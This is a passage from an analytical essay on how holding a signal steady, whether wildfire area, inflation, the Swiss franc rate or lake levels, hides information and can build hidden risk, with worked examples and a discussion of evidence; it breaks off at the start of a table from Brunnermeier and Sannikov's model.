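American agencies have recently moved back towards putting out every fire. *Burgum's wildfire mandate* (Richards, 2026) reports that in April the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, told senior officials to presume "a full suppression strategy applied to every wildfire" on his department's land. In the *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026), U.S. Forest Service chief Tom Schultz applied the same strategy to every unplanned fire in the national forests. He cited as progress the previous year, when the forests recorded their most fires since 2016 but the agency kept the area burned to nearly half the ten-year average.

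By that measure, a fire that clears the undergrowth from 1,000 acres and leaves the large trees standing counts as much against the agency as one that kills everything on 1,000 acres. Official vocabulary may also make it harder to tell mild fires from severe ones. In the memorandum *Federal Wildland Fire Terminology and Systems/Tools Alignment Requirements*, Wilcox (2026) ordered federal fire agencies to stop using the terms "managed fire" and "less than full suppression" for fires under federal jurisdiction. If the reporting systems no longer identify the fires that managers allowed to burn, researchers will find it harder to compare them with the rest.

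The next season was one of the worst on record. CBS News' *Firefighters struggle with staffing, equipment shortages amid record wildfire season* reported that 8.5 million acres (3.4 million hectares) had burned across the country, the most by that point in any year since at least 1983. Drought explains the timing much better than the suppression of fires in 2025, which added only one year of unburned fuel to a century's accumulation. According to Grist's *America is losing its war against wildfire*, nearly 73% of the region between the Rockies and the Pacific ranges was in severe to exceptional drought. The Forest Service had also lost about 16% of its staff the year before. Because conditions like drought vary from year to year, the small area burned in 2025 is also weak evidence that full suppression works.

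Vicki Christiansen, a former chief of the Forest Service, has suggested that pressure to put fires out quickly may have contributed to this year's firefighter deaths. Utah Public Radio's *This year's deadly fire season has slowed down* (2026) reported 18 deaths by mid-October, against a ten-year average of 15.5 for a full year, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The Forest Service replied that attacking fires early keeps them from growing into long, complex incidents that are more dangerous for crews. This is a strong argument for any individual fire, and Kreider and colleagues accept full suppression near buildings. But even if the agency is right about each fire, its policy could still make the forest more dangerous over thirty years.

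Dan Dallas, who commands crews on large fires for the Forest Service, told Grist he had come to see his work as only "deferring risk" to places he would have to come back and protect again. In August 2023 he was sent to fires in northern California when rain and coastal fog had made conditions mild. He, the local forest supervisor and the Karuk Tribe let the fires creep along the forest floor, which removed fuel from about 50,000 acres. The agency's current scoring would count all of those acres as a failure.

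Managers can also set mild fires themselves, and Schultz asks in the letter for more of this in the areas at highest risk. But Parks and colleagues cite estimates that deliberate burning would have to increase ten- to a hundredfold. *The Trump administration upended how the West fights wildfires* (Becker, Alonzo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a former Forest Service forester who said it would never "scratch the surface" of the area that needs to burn.

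### Spraying the budworm

Canadian foresters tried to suppress insects in much the same way, spraying insecticide on the eastern forests in the 1950s and 1960s to stop outbreaks of spruce budworm. Holling reports in his 1996 essay that the spraying preserved the supply of wood for the pulp and paper industry, because the trees kept more of their needles and lived longer. Companies responded by building more mills.

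But foliage is also the budworm's food. Spraying kept the insects at a moderate level over large areas of partly protected forest. The forest became more uniform, and foresters had to keep monitoring and spraying to hold the insects at that level. Holling concluded that any outbreak that escaped control would now kill more trees, over a larger area, than any seen before, and that more mills would depend on those trees. Foresters could not have seen any of this from the number of trees lost in a year.

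The essay gives no figures for the sprayed forest and doesn't compare it with an unsprayed one, so it is weaker evidence for the mechanism than the fire research. Some of the vulnerability also came from the new mills rather than from any change in the trees. By the 1980s, Holling himself had come to think that such a decline was temporary and that a crisis could push people to learn and reform.

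### Cox's diagram of the theory

To separate the causes that Holling and Meffe's thesis combines, Cox drew a diagram that also covers the work of two other critics of central planning, James Scott and James Acheson. It has four paths:

- *Enabling*: a powerful central authority, advised by technical experts, takes charge of a system that it understands poorly, while local people have little say.
- *Panacea*: the authority applies one remedy everywhere, and in some places it does not fit.
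- *Suppression*: the authority reduces the system to one or two outputs that it can measure, and its efforts to control them destroy functions that the simplified picture leaves out. The system becomes less resilient and then deteriorates.
- *Lock-in*: the authority treats the symptoms with more of the same remedy, because people have invested in it and depend on it.

Only the suppression path involves a loss of variation, and that variation need not be fluctuation over time. Cox takes an example from Scott's history of German forestry. Foresters who wanted timber planted a single species of conifer, and the forest lost its hollow trees and much of its animal life. They then put up nest boxes for the birds, raised ant colonies for schoolchildren to tend, and brought back the missing spiders. The foresters were clearly treating symptoms, but they had removed species diversity, so the example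 provides little evidence about the effect of steadying a harvest.

American fire policy follows all four paths, so it is hard to single out one as the cause. The 10 a.m. rule was a panacea, since it applied equally to dry pine forests that needed frequent fire and to high-elevation spruce forests that did not. Lock-in may work through public opinion. Kreider and colleagues suggest that when crews put out the mild fires, people see only the terrifying ones and become less willing to let any fire burn.

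Cox also gives a counter-argument to the suppression path, which is that managing for one goal can protect everything the goal depends on. The U.S. Endangered Species Act largely relies on this idea, since agencies that protect the habitat a chosen species needs also protect much else that lives there. The argument also applies to fire. An agency judged by how many large old pines survive would have a reason to allow mild fires, because the pines depend on them, while an agency judged by acres burned would not. A single measure can therefore be safe if the system must stay healthy for the measure to stay high.

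Cox also does not think the failures of central control justify having no control at all. Without control, users tend to exhaust a shared resource. Local communities can also become locked into quick technical fixes, and a timber company may simplify a forest as ruthlessly as a state does. For Cox, the practical question is how much control to use and what kind.

### Missing successes

Cox's paper makes the theory easier to test, because a researcher could look for each element of his diagram in a new case, but it does not test the theory. He based the diagram on the work of writers who had illustrated their arguments with failures, and a collection of failures can make control look harmful even when it has no effect.

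Suppose there are 200 tightly controlled ecosystems and 200 loosely controlled ones, and 20 of each collapse. Someone who studies only the collapses under tight control will find 20 cases, and in every one, control came before the collapse. Even if tight control had halved the risk, she would still find ten such cases. To learn whether control mattered, she would also need the 20 collapses under loose control and the 180 tightly controlled systems that survived, but few people write about a lake where managers kept the water steady and the ecosystem survived.

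A supporter of the theory can always say that a calm, tightly managed forest has not collapsed yet. If the managers change course before it does, Holling's revised account also allows for that. For the theory to be testable, its supporters would have to state beforehand which variation is critical, how soon a given kind of control should cause damage, and how much damage it should cause.

The fire research is less exposed to this problem than the older case studies. Parks and colleagues used every site in the network that met their standard for fire scars, regardless of what happened there later, and they reported the one region out of nine that had burned more than expected. The Jemez Mountains are a more selective choice, because Wion and colleagues describe them as both a prominent illustration of forest loss and the most densely sampled landscape in North America.

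A fairer test would start with all the forests where agencies suppressed fire and count how many now burn more severely. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* (2015) reviewed regional trends and found that, over the preceding decades, the area burned severely had increased in the southern Rockies and in parts of Arizona and New Mexico, but not in the northern Rockies or the Pacific Northwest. Early studies of the Sierra Nevada found an increase, but a later one with more complete data found none. Agencies had fought fires in all of these regions, so suppression alone does not predict where severe fire will increase.

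## Why a stabilised signal stops carrying information

Fire crews who put out mild fires change the forest. But even when smoothing leaves a system unharmed, it removes information, because people learn about a system partly by watching it fluctuate. A manager who removes the fluctuations has to learn the same things some other way.

### Friedman's thermostat

In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with no thermostat in a very variable climate, and inflation after that to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good thermostat. He meant this as praise for the Federal Reserve, but the comparison also shows why it is hard to learn from a quantity that someone controls well.

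Let *d* be the outdoor temperature's deviation from its average, with a variance of 1. The heating offsets a share *k* of it, and small disturbances such as open doors and cooking add a noise *e* with a standard deviation of 0.1. The indoor temperature's deviation is then

*y* = (1 − *k*)*d* + *e*.

If one unit is 10 degrees, the outdoor temperature typically strays 10 degrees from its average, and the noise is about 1 degree.

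Suppose someone can see only the indoor thermometer and wants to know the weather. If *d* and *e* are normal and independent, the covariance of *d* and *y* is 1 − *k*, and the variance of *y* is (1 − *k*)² + 0.01. Knowing *y* therefore reduces the variance of *d* from 1 to

1 − (1 − *k*)² / ((1 − *k*)² + 0.01) = 0.01 / ((1 − *k*)² + 0.01).

Information theorists measure this gain in *bits*. For normal variables, each bit halves the standard deviation of the remaining error, so the indoor temperature carries

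½ log₂(1 + (1 − *k*)²/0.01)

bits about the weather. With no heating, that is 3.3 bits, and the observer can work out the outdoor temperature to within about 1 degree. When the heating offsets 90% of the weather, it is 0.5 bits, and the typical error is 7 degrees. With a perfect thermostat the indoor temperature carries no information about the weather at all.

The information has moved to the *control effort*, which is whatever the manager uses or does to hold the signal steady, in this case the fuel. If fuel use varies in proportion to *kd* and the fuel meter has the same noise as the thermometer, the meter carries ½ log₂(1 + *k*²/0.01) bits.

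| Share of the weather offset | Variance of indoor temperature | Bits about the weather from the thermometer | Bits about the weather from the fuel meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 3.3 |

A person who keeps only a house's temperature record will know that the house was comfortable, but not whether the winter was mild or the furnace ran at full power every night. If they also keep the fuel bills, they lose almost no information.

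The data can also badly mislead the observer about whether the heating works. The economist Nick Rowe explained why in a passage that appears in *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It). In a house with a good thermostat, the amount of oil burned has a strong negative correlation with the outdoor temperature but no correlation with the indoor temperature. Someone who inferred cause from correlation would conclude that the furnace has no effect on the house and that switching it off would save money. With a slightly worse thermostat, the furnace would even seem to cool the house. If the heating offsets 90% of the weather's effect, fuel use and indoor temperature have a correlation of about −0.7, because the house is a little colder on the days when the furnace burns the most oil.

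Friedman's own figures show this pattern. He uses the *quantity equation*, in which the stock of money times its *velocity* (how often the average dollar is spent in a year) equals prices times output. Velocity rose to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and was back on trend by mid-2003. The Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2% a year during the rise and let it reach 7.5% during the fall, while inflation stayed low and fairly steady. A reader who compared only money and inflation would see money growth more than double with hardly any effect on prices. Friedman interprets the figures as showing that money mattered throughout, and that total spending would have grown 4.3 percentage points a year more slowly if money growth had stayed at 3.2%.

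The figures don't prove Friedman right, though. Economists calculate velocity by dividing total spending by the stock of money, rather than observing it separately, so whenever spending grows steadily, faster money growth must appear as falling velocity. Friedman himself says that the Federal Reserve operated by fixing a short-term interest rate, and a central bank that does this supplies however much money people want to hold at that rate. Households may just have wanted to hold more money after 1997. A monetarist and a sceptic can therefore interpret the same steady inflation in opposite ways, and more years of equally steady inflation would not show which of them is right.

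The thermostat suggests one way a statistical regularity can collapse when a system is controlled, as Goodhart's law predicts, while the underlying cause still works as before. It poorly explains the breakdowns Goodhart had in mind, because inflation in the early 1970s was far from steady.

### The missing Phillips curve

Economists have had a similar argument about the *Phillips curve*, the tendency of inflation to rise when the economy produces more than its normal capacity. In recent decades this relation has been hard to find in the data, and some have concluded that it has weakened or disappeared. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argue in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (2019) that it would be hard to find even if it always held, as long as the central bank set policy well.

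Two equations are enough to show a simple version of the argument. Let π be the deviation of inflation from its target and *x* the output gap, and suppose the true Phillips curve is π = 0.5*x* + *s*, where *s* is a cost shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, with a variance of 1. The central bank chooses *x* to minimise π² + *x*². Substituting the curve into this sum and setting its derivative to zero gives *x* = −0.5π, so the bank lets output fall half a point below capacity for each point of excess inflation. Combining this rule with the curve gives π = 0.8*s* and *x* = −0.4*s*.

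Every observation lies on the line π = −2*x*. A statistician who plots inflation against the output gap will therefore find a steep downward slope, even though the true curve slopes upwards. The slope they find depends on the bank's priorities as well as on the curve. Shocks to demand would have traced out the true curve, but the bank has offset them all by changing the interest rate. Like the weather in the heated house, these shocks appear only in the record of the bank's interest rate changes.

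If the bank makes mistakes, some demand shocks reach output. When these shocks have a variance of 0.64, the downward and upward tendencies cancel and the fitted slope is exactly zero, so the Phillips curve seems to have disappeared. When the variance is 4, the fitted slope is about 0.4, close to the true 0.5. The worse the bank controls demand, the more easily economists can measure the Phillips curve, which the bank relies on to control inflation.

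A flat scatter of points could result from good policy and a steep Phillips curve, or from a flat curve. The argument therefore removes a piece of evidence against the curve, but doesn't show that the curve is as steep as it used to be. McLeay and Tenreyro look for evidence for the curve in regional data. A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it cannot offset both a boom in one city and a slump in another, and the differences between cities still carry information.

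### Targeting a forecast

Money takes about two years to affect prices, by Friedman's estimate, so a central bank has to act on forecasts. Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford found in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997) that the bank generally cannot leave the forecasting entirely to others and adjust policy until private forecasters expect inflation to be on target.

Suppose forecasters can tell how far inflation would stray from its target if the bank did nothing. Call this *z*, with a variance of 1. The bank cannot see *z*, but for every point by which the forecast *F* exceeds the target, it lowers inflation by *b* points. The forecasters know this and allow for it, so *F* = *z* − *bF*, which gives

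*F* = *z* / (1 + *b*).

The more strongly the bank reacts to the forecast, the closer the forecast stays to the target and the less it varies with *z*. If the bank required the forecast always to equal the target, the forecast would never vary, and the bank would have nothing to react to. It would then fail to offset *z*, and the forecasters would have no reason to expect inflation to be on target, so no set of beliefs and actions is consistent with the policy.

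A bank that stops short of this still has a problem if it measures the forecasts imperfectly. If the survey of forecasters has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bank reacts to the error as well, and the variance of inflation is 1/(1 + *b*)² + 0.01*b*². This falls from 1 with no reaction to about 0.14 when *b* is 2.4, and then rises again. At *b* = 9, the forecast carries only half a bit of information about *z*, as the thermometer did when the heating offset 90% of the weather, and the variance of inflation has risen to 0.82. At *b* = 10, the policy is slightly worse than doing nothing.

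The homeowner can avoid this problem with an outdoor sensor, because the heating doesn't change the weather. Bernanke and Woodford give central banks similar advice. They accept that private forecasts may contain useful information, but conclude that a bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

### The Swiss franc floor

From 6 September 2011 to 15 January 2015, the Swiss National Bank kept the price of a euro from falling below 1.20 francs. Zurbrügg (2015), a member of the bank's governing board, said in the speech *After the minimum exchange rate* that this minimum rate served the economy well by partly correcting a massive overvaluation of the franc. To maintain it, the bank promised to buy as much foreign currency as necessary.

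The exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc barely moved in the days before the Swiss National Bank stopped defending its floor. According to Models and Risk's *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models* (2015), a euro cost 1.2014 francs on 6 January and 1.201 on each of the four trading days from 9 to 14 January. Yet Jordan (2015), who chaired the bank's governing board, recalls in *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate* that in this same fortnight the bank could have defended the floor only through purchases "of rapidly increasing magnitude". The board dropped the floor on 15 January, and the euro ended the day at 1.028 francs. It had fallen much further during the day, by almost 40% within minutes according to *VAR limits*.

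Banks measure such risks largely from past price movements. A common measure is *value-at-risk*, the loss that a position should exceed on only one day in a hundred. In *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, Danielsson (2015) applied six standard methods to the exchange rate. The data page accompanying his article gives the results for a €1,000 position. The table's last column shows the forecasts two trading days after the shock.

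| Method | 15 January, using 1,000 days of data | 15 January, using 500 days | 19 January, using 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | €14.0 | €6.8 | €14.9 |
| Extreme value theory | €13.9 | €6.4 | €15.9 |
| Moving average | €11.4 | €4.9 | €16.2 |
| Student-t GARCH | €2.1 | €2.8 | €218.0 |
| GARCH | €1.7 | €1.8 | €123.5 |
| Exponentially weighted average | €1.6 | €1.6 | €89.4 |

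The three methods at the bottom give most weight to recent days. Between 6 and 15 January, the exponentially weighted average's risk estimate fell 18%, from €1.93 to €1.59, while the pressure on the floor was growing. The loss on 15 January was about €144, roughly ninety times the estimate.

The methods at the top look more prudent only because their data went back far enough. A window of a thousand trading days before January 2015 reaches back to early 2011 and includes the violent movements that led the bank to set the floor. A five-hundred-day window falls entirely within the period of the floor, and using it reduces these three estimates by half or more. If the floor had lasted a few years longer, the thousand-day window would have excluded those earlier movements too.

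One large loss does not refute a value-at-risk figure, because the figure does not estimate how large the loss will be on the one day in a hundred that exceeds it. The models' implied probabilities are harder to defend. Two of the methods gave the event a probability so small that the computer returned zero. Student-t GARCH, which allows for unusually large movements, gave once in 2.1 million years in the column and once in 13.9 million on the data page, and neither number is believable. Extreme value theory gave about once a century, which Danielsson calls somewhat reasonable. But that figure also depended on the data from before the floor, and with 500 days of data it becomes once in about 4,900 years.

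After the shock, the methods that had given the lowest risk estimates gave the highest. Danielsson considers these equally wrong, because the franc had jumped from an artificial price to its market value, and once that gap had closed, the jump was no guide to later movements. He distinguishes *perceived risk*, which models calculate from past prices, from *actual risk*, and thinks simple economic reasoning would have done better than the models. The franc had risen sharply in 2011 and only the bank's increasingly costly purchases were holding it down, so it was at least somewhat likely that the bank would stop, and a large jump would then be inevitable.

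That reasoning uses the control effort, and the record of that effort does contain much information that the exchange rate lacked. The bank's foreign currency holdings grew from about 220 billion francs in August 2011 to 490 billion at the end of 2014, about 75% of Switzerland's yearly output, according to Danthine's *Swiss monetary policy facts... and fiction*. Days before the bank abandoned the floor, Gulf Times' *Swiss forex reserves hit record high after Dec intervention* reported that reserves had risen more sharply in December than at any time since the summer of 2012. The bank later said that defending the floor would have cost about 100 billion francs in January alone.

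The bank's purchases were far from a clear warning, though. The bank spent 188 billion francs on them in 2012, according to FXStreet (2016), and the floor held. It bought nothing in 2013 and 25.8 billion in 2014, as Business Recorder reported. Anyone judging by purchases alone would have expected the floor to break more than two years too early and would have thought it safest in 2013. Danthine, who sat on the bank's governing board, attributes the floor's success mainly to its credibility, and a promise that everyone believes can hold a price without any spending. When that happens, neither the price nor the purchases show how much pressure would appear if people stopped believing the promise.

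Outsiders also learned of the effort late and only roughly. FXStreet notes that the bank rarely says outright that it has intervened, so analysts estimate its purchases from its reserves and from commercial banks' deposits with it. Reserves are a rough guide. They rose by 32 billion francs in December 2014, more than the bank bought in the whole year, so at least a fifth of the rise must have come from something else, such as an increase in the franc value of the dollars it already owned. The bank published the exact purchases for 2014 in its annual report, after it had abandoned the floor.

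### When recovery slows

Many ecologists hope to detect an approaching break in a lake or fishery from its fluctuations, which the risk models failed to do for the franc. An *early-warning signal* is a statistical change, such as rising variance, that can occur before a system crosses a threshold. An ecosystem that nobody steadies may fluctuate more as it nears the threshold, unlike a currency held by an exchange-rate floor.

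In the ball-and-valley picture, the slopes often become gentler before a valley disappears, so the ball takes longer to roll back. Theorists call this *critical slowing down*. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives the return time as 1/|λ|, where λ is the rate at which a small deviation shrinks. As the system nears the threshold, λ approaches zero and the return time grows without limit. Shocks then accumulate, as they did under the 60% sluice-gate rule.

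The logistic fishery with a fixed catch behaves this way. At a catch of 100 fish a year, the stock settles at about 724, and 78% of any small deviation remains after a year. The share that remains rises to 90% at a catch of 120 and to about 96% at 124, just below the largest catch the stock can sustain. If each year's shock has a variance of 1, the stock's variance at these three catches is 2.5, 5.3 and 11.4. The *autocorrelation*, the correlation between one year's stock and the next, equals the share that remains, so it also rises. A biologist who surveyed the stock could see both increases, but someone who looked only at the landings could not, because the landings are the same every year.

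Now suppose a lake's carry-over rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as pollution builds up. Left alone, its variance would rise from 1.33 to 5.26. But a manager who has orders to keep it at 1.33 offsets part of each deviation, and a larger part as the lake slows down. By the end, she is offsetting 0.4 of each deviation, so the level follows

*x*(*t*) = 0.9*x*(*t* − 1) − 0.4*x*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*),

which is the same as a lake with a carry-over of 0.5.

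| Carry-over of the lake itself | Variance if nobody intervenes | Share of each deviation offset | Variance under control | Typical yearly correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.46 |

The variance and autocorrelation under control are the same in every row of the table, and only the corrections change. Carpenter and colleagues warned of this masking.

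While the control lasts, the lake's level really is stable, because the managed lake recovers from a shock as quickly as it used to. But that recovery depends more and more on the manager. If there is a threshold 3 units below the normal level, the managed lake is below it in about 0.5% of years. If her budget runs out when the lake's own carry-over is 0.9, that rises to nearly 10%, and a chart of the lake's level would not have shown this risk beforehand.

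The size of the manager's corrections is informative here because she keeps changing her rule. If she had offset 0.4 of each deviation from the start, the variance would have risen only from 1.01 to 1.33 as the lake slowed down, and her typical correction from 0.40 to 0.46. Neither change would stand out in a few decades of data. She could still recover the lake's own carry-over by adding 0.4 to the measured autocorrelation, which rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but only if she knows that a correction of one unit moves the lake by one unit. She cannot learn this from her records. Every correction was the same fraction of the deviation, so less effective corrections to a lake that recovers faster by itself would have produced the same data. Rowe's homeowner has the same difficulty with the furnace. To separate the two effects, the manager would have to vary her corrections deliberately.

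### How reliable the warnings are in practice

Masking early-warning signals matters less if they carried little information to begin with, and their record is mixed. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O’Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested them on long records of plankton from nine lakes, including Mendota, Windermere and Zurich. It first identified which lakes had crossed a threshold in the sense that the theory requires. To qualify, a lake's plankton had to show a sudden jump over time, a matching jump in response to a small change in conditions (temperature, nitrate and phosphorus), two separate clusters of density, and signs that the change did not simply reverse when conditions did. The phytoplankton of two lakes and the zooplankton of two others qualified. Several other lakes had changed abruptly without meeting these criteria, and within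 one lake the phytoplankton could cross a threshold while the zooplankton did not.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether each method, given only the data from before the jump, could distinguish the 44 series heading for a transition from the 242 that were not. The best methods combined several kinds of plankton and gave a warning when an indicator exceeded a limit as new data came in. They were right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but the uncertainty was so wide that neither figure is clearly better than chance. The classic method, which looks for a rising trend in one indicator over a moving window, was right only 29% of the time with yearly data. The researchers had already chosen the best way to remove trends and seasons for each method, so a manager working with a new lake should expect lower accuracy.

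Results from the machine-learning model EWSNet show how a high detection rate can mislead. One version recognised 92% of the monthly series that were approaching a transition, but correctly cleared only 20% of those that were not. With the mix of series in this test, only about 17% of its warnings would be right, compared with 15% if series were picked at random. The other version, which used rescaled data, had the opposite fault and missed nearly nine transitions in ten. O'Brien and colleagues used the model without the lake-by-lake tuning its developers recommend, and they concede that the first version might suit a manager for whom a missed collapse is much worse than an unnecessary intervention.

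Some of these failures follow from the theory. Critical slowing down occurs when conditions change gradually and the valley flattens. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe transitions that give no warning because a large random shock throws the system over the ridge or conditions change faster than the system can follow. Slowing down can also precede a harmless, gradual change. They call the signals necessary but not sufficient for an approaching transition, although their exceptions suggest the signals are not strictly necessary either.

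In some models the variance even falls as the system approaches the threshold. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite work by Titus and Watson in which a slow change squeezes the valley instead of flattening it. The ball returns faster and strays less while the ridge moves closer, so it resembles the ball in the steep, narrow valley described earlier. Variance alone therefore can't show whether a lake with shrinking fluctuations is recovering, being steadied by a manager, or approaching a threshold.

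Researchers have tried to guard against false readings by calculating the recovery rate from both the autocorrelation and the variance, and trusting the result when the two estimates agree. *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* (Liu, Morr and colleagues, 2026) shows that this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In a series without gaps, one estimate follows almost entirely from the other, and any difference depends mainly on how extreme the first data point is. The two agree even for a series of random numbers that has no resilience to measure. They would also agree in the managed lake, where both would indicate a carry-over of 0.5 when the lake's own is 0.9.

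Gaps in the data weaken the agreement between variance and autocorrelation for reasons unrelated to the ecosystem. A missing value removes one observation from the variance but two pairs from the autocorrelation, so the two calculations no longer use the same data. Cloud blocks many satellite readings, and in one widely used vegetation dataset 66% of the values for evergreen broadleaf forest were missing, compared with 1.6% for closed shrubland. Earlier researchers had noticed that the two indicators agree less well in high-biomass forests. Liu and colleagues reproduced most of that pattern with artificial data in which every vegetation type had the same dynamics and only the share of missing values differed.

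Outliers are more dangerous because they make a system look more resilient than it is. A stray reading has little relation to the readings around it, so it lowers the measured autocorrelation and makes recovery look faster. If random errors add a quarter to the variance of a series whose true autocorrelation is 0.9, the measured autocorrelation is only 0.72. Liu and colleagues warn that this could lead people to overestimate the resilience of tropical forests and to notice a coming transition too late.

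The warnings have worked under better conditions. In the summer of 2015, researchers fertilised Peter Lake, a small lake in Michigan, to cause an algal bloom, and left neighbouring Paul Lake unfertilised. *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) describes how sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll every five minutes for 119 days. The researchers began fertilising on day 152 of the year and stopped on day 180 because rising autocorrelation indicated a coming bloom. In their later analysis, Batt and colleagues found that autocorrelation had risen sharply in Peter Lake relative to Paul Lake, and that it made little difference whether they used the raw readings or averaged them over longer periods. This is encouraging for managers who cannot choose how often their sensors report.

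Few managers, though, have an untreated twin of their lake or know exactly what is pushing it towards a threshold. The researchers also had no reason to hold the chlorophyll steady in the weeks before the warning, so nothing masked the warning. Because they then stopped the fertiliser, they could not see what would otherwise have happened in Peter Lake. When someone acts on a warning and no disaster follows, the record looks the same as after a false alarm. Nobody had fertilised Paul Lake, so it cannot show whether the warning was correct. Testing that requires a lake that keeps receiving fertiliser after the warning.

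## How measured calm leads people to take more risk

When prices or river levels have fluctuated little for some years, people estimate that the risk is low and loosen their limits on how much they stake. Their exposure grows, so the next large shock does more damage than it would have before the calm. This can happen whether the calm was due to luck or to a manager smoothing the signal.

### Minsky's hypothesis

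The economist Hyman Minsky based a theory of financial crises on a similar idea. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorts borrowers by how well their income covers their debts. A *hedge* borrower can pay the interest and the principal out of income. A *speculative* borrower can pay the interest but has to take out a new loan when the old one falls due. A *Ponzi* borrower cannot pay even the interest, and has to sell assets or go deeper into debt.

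Suppose a firm earns 60 a year, borrows at 5%, and must repay a twentieth of its debt each year. If it owes 500, it pays 25 in interest and 25 in principal, so it is a hedge borrower. If it owes 1,000, it can pay the 50 of interest but not the 50 of principal as well, so it is a speculative borrower. If it owes 1,500, the interest alone is 75, so it is a Ponzi borrower. If the interest rate rose to 7%, a firm owing 500 could just make its payments, but a firm owing 1,000 would owe 70 in interest and become a Ponzi borrower.

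Minsky argues that an economy made up mostly of hedge borrowers tends to return to equilibrium, while one with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers tends to amplify disturbances. He adds that long prosperity moves an economy from hedge finance towards the other two, partly because bankers are "merchants of debt" who profit from finding new ways to lend. If the authorities then raise interest rates to fight inflation, many borrowers have to sell assets to meet their payments, and asset prices are likely to collapse. Minsky calls the first two claims theorems, but the essay does not prove them.

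The essay is about prosperity rather than low measured fluctuation, and one can occur without the other: profits can be high while share prices swing widely. Applying the theory to a smoothed signal therefore also requires explaining how low volatility leads to more borrowing. Banks' own risk limits are one explanation.

### A bank's value-at-risk limit

Suppose a bank has equity (its owners' money) of 10, and its rule is that value-at-risk must not exceed equity. If returns follow a normal distribution, a loss exceeds 2.33 standard deviations in about one period out of a hundred. With a volatility of σ per period, the most the bank may hold in assets is therefore

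*A* = 10 / (2.33σ).

At a volatility of 2%, the limit on the bank's assets is about 215. If measured volatility falls to 1%, the limit rises to about 429, and the bank can borrow to buy the additional assets. At the old limit, a 3% loss on its assets would have cost the bank 6.4, leaving 3.6 of equity. At the new limit, the same percentage loss costs 12.9, which exceeds its entire equity of 10.

The higher limit is harmless if losses of every size have shrunk in proportion to volatility. A 3% loss would then be as rare as a 6% loss used to be, and the bank would still lose all its equity in only one period out of a hundred. But if measured volatility has fallen to 1% while true volatility is still 2%, a loss of 2.33% wipes out the bank, and losses at least that large occur in about 12% of periods. The limit is also too loose if everyday movements have become smaller but rare shocks have not,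 as with the Swiss franc while the central bank defended its floor.

After a loss, the same rule forces the bank to sell. Suppose the bank with 429 in assets loses 1%, or 4.3. Its equity falls to 5.7, which supports only 245 in assets, so it must sell about 180. If the loss also pushes measured volatility back up to 2%, the limit drops to about 122 and the bank must sell 71% of its assets. When many banks do this at once, they drive prices down and cause one another further losses.

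### Do banks follow the rule?

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, tested the rule on five American investment banks. *Leverage* is the ratio of a bank's assets to its equity. If a bank always keeps equity equal to its value-at-risk, halving its value-at-risk per dollar of assets should double its leverage. Leverage did rise when measured risk fell, but the estimates imply that halving the risk raised it by only 30% to 40%.

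There is better evidence that banks cut back when measured risk rises than that they expand when it falls. In a group of eight large banks that included these five, measured risk hardly moved between 2001 and early 2007, so those years show little about how banks respond to a fall. Measured risk then rose sharply in the financial crisis. In the second half of 2008 the banks cut their leverage by more than five times its usual standard deviation, while their ratio of value-at-risk to equity barely changed. By then they were following the rule closely, so they withdrew credit when the financial system was under the most stress.

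The result also depends on how one measures equity. Adrian and Shin use book equity, the value of a bank's assets minus its debts, because they want to explain lending. If they instead use the market value of the bank's shares, leverage moves in the opposite direction and tends to be low in booms, when share prices are high. A supervisor watching only the market-based ratio could think banks were becoming safer while they were borrowing more to expand.

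Banks might follow such a rule even if no regulator required it. In Adrian and Shin's model, a bank can secretly buy assets that pay less on average but have a greater chance of a very high return. This gamble becomes more tempting as the bank borrows more, because its creditors bear much of the loss if it fails. Creditors therefore limit their lending to the amount at which the bank would still avoid the gamble. Under fairly general assumptions about extreme losses, this limit keeps the bank's probability of failure fixed, so creditors allow more debt when they expect calm. If they have judged the risk correctly, the bank is no more likely to fail than before.

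### The volatility paradox

Crises can happen even when people know the risk accurately, according to *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (Brunnermeier and Sannikov, 2014). The model economy contains households and *experts*, who use capital more productively than households do. In the basic version, experts can raise money from households only by issuing risk-free debt. Everyone is indifferent to risk for its own sake and knows how large the random shocks to capital typically are. Experts are less patient than households, so once they have a comfortable buffer of their own money, they spend any further profits.

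A shock to capital reduces the experts' wealth by a larger percentage than it reduces the value of the capital, because they have borrowed. When their buffer is full, they absorb the loss by spending less, and the price of capital hardly moves. After a run of bad shocks, they have to sell capital to households, who will pay less for it. The lower price reduces the experts' wealth again, which forces further sales. If each round of losses is a fraction φ of the previous one, the total loss is 1/(1 − φ) times the original. With φ at 0.8, the total is five times the original loss.

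Brunnermeier and Sannikov call the volatility that this process adds *endogenous risk* and the original shocks *exogenous risk*. They calculated what happens in one numerical example as exogenous risk falls. In the table, a crisis is any time when households hold some of the capital.

| Exogenous risk | Experts' own money, as a share of capital in normal times | Highest endogenous risk | Share of time in crisis | Expected time until a crisis (model years) |
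|---|---|---|---|---|
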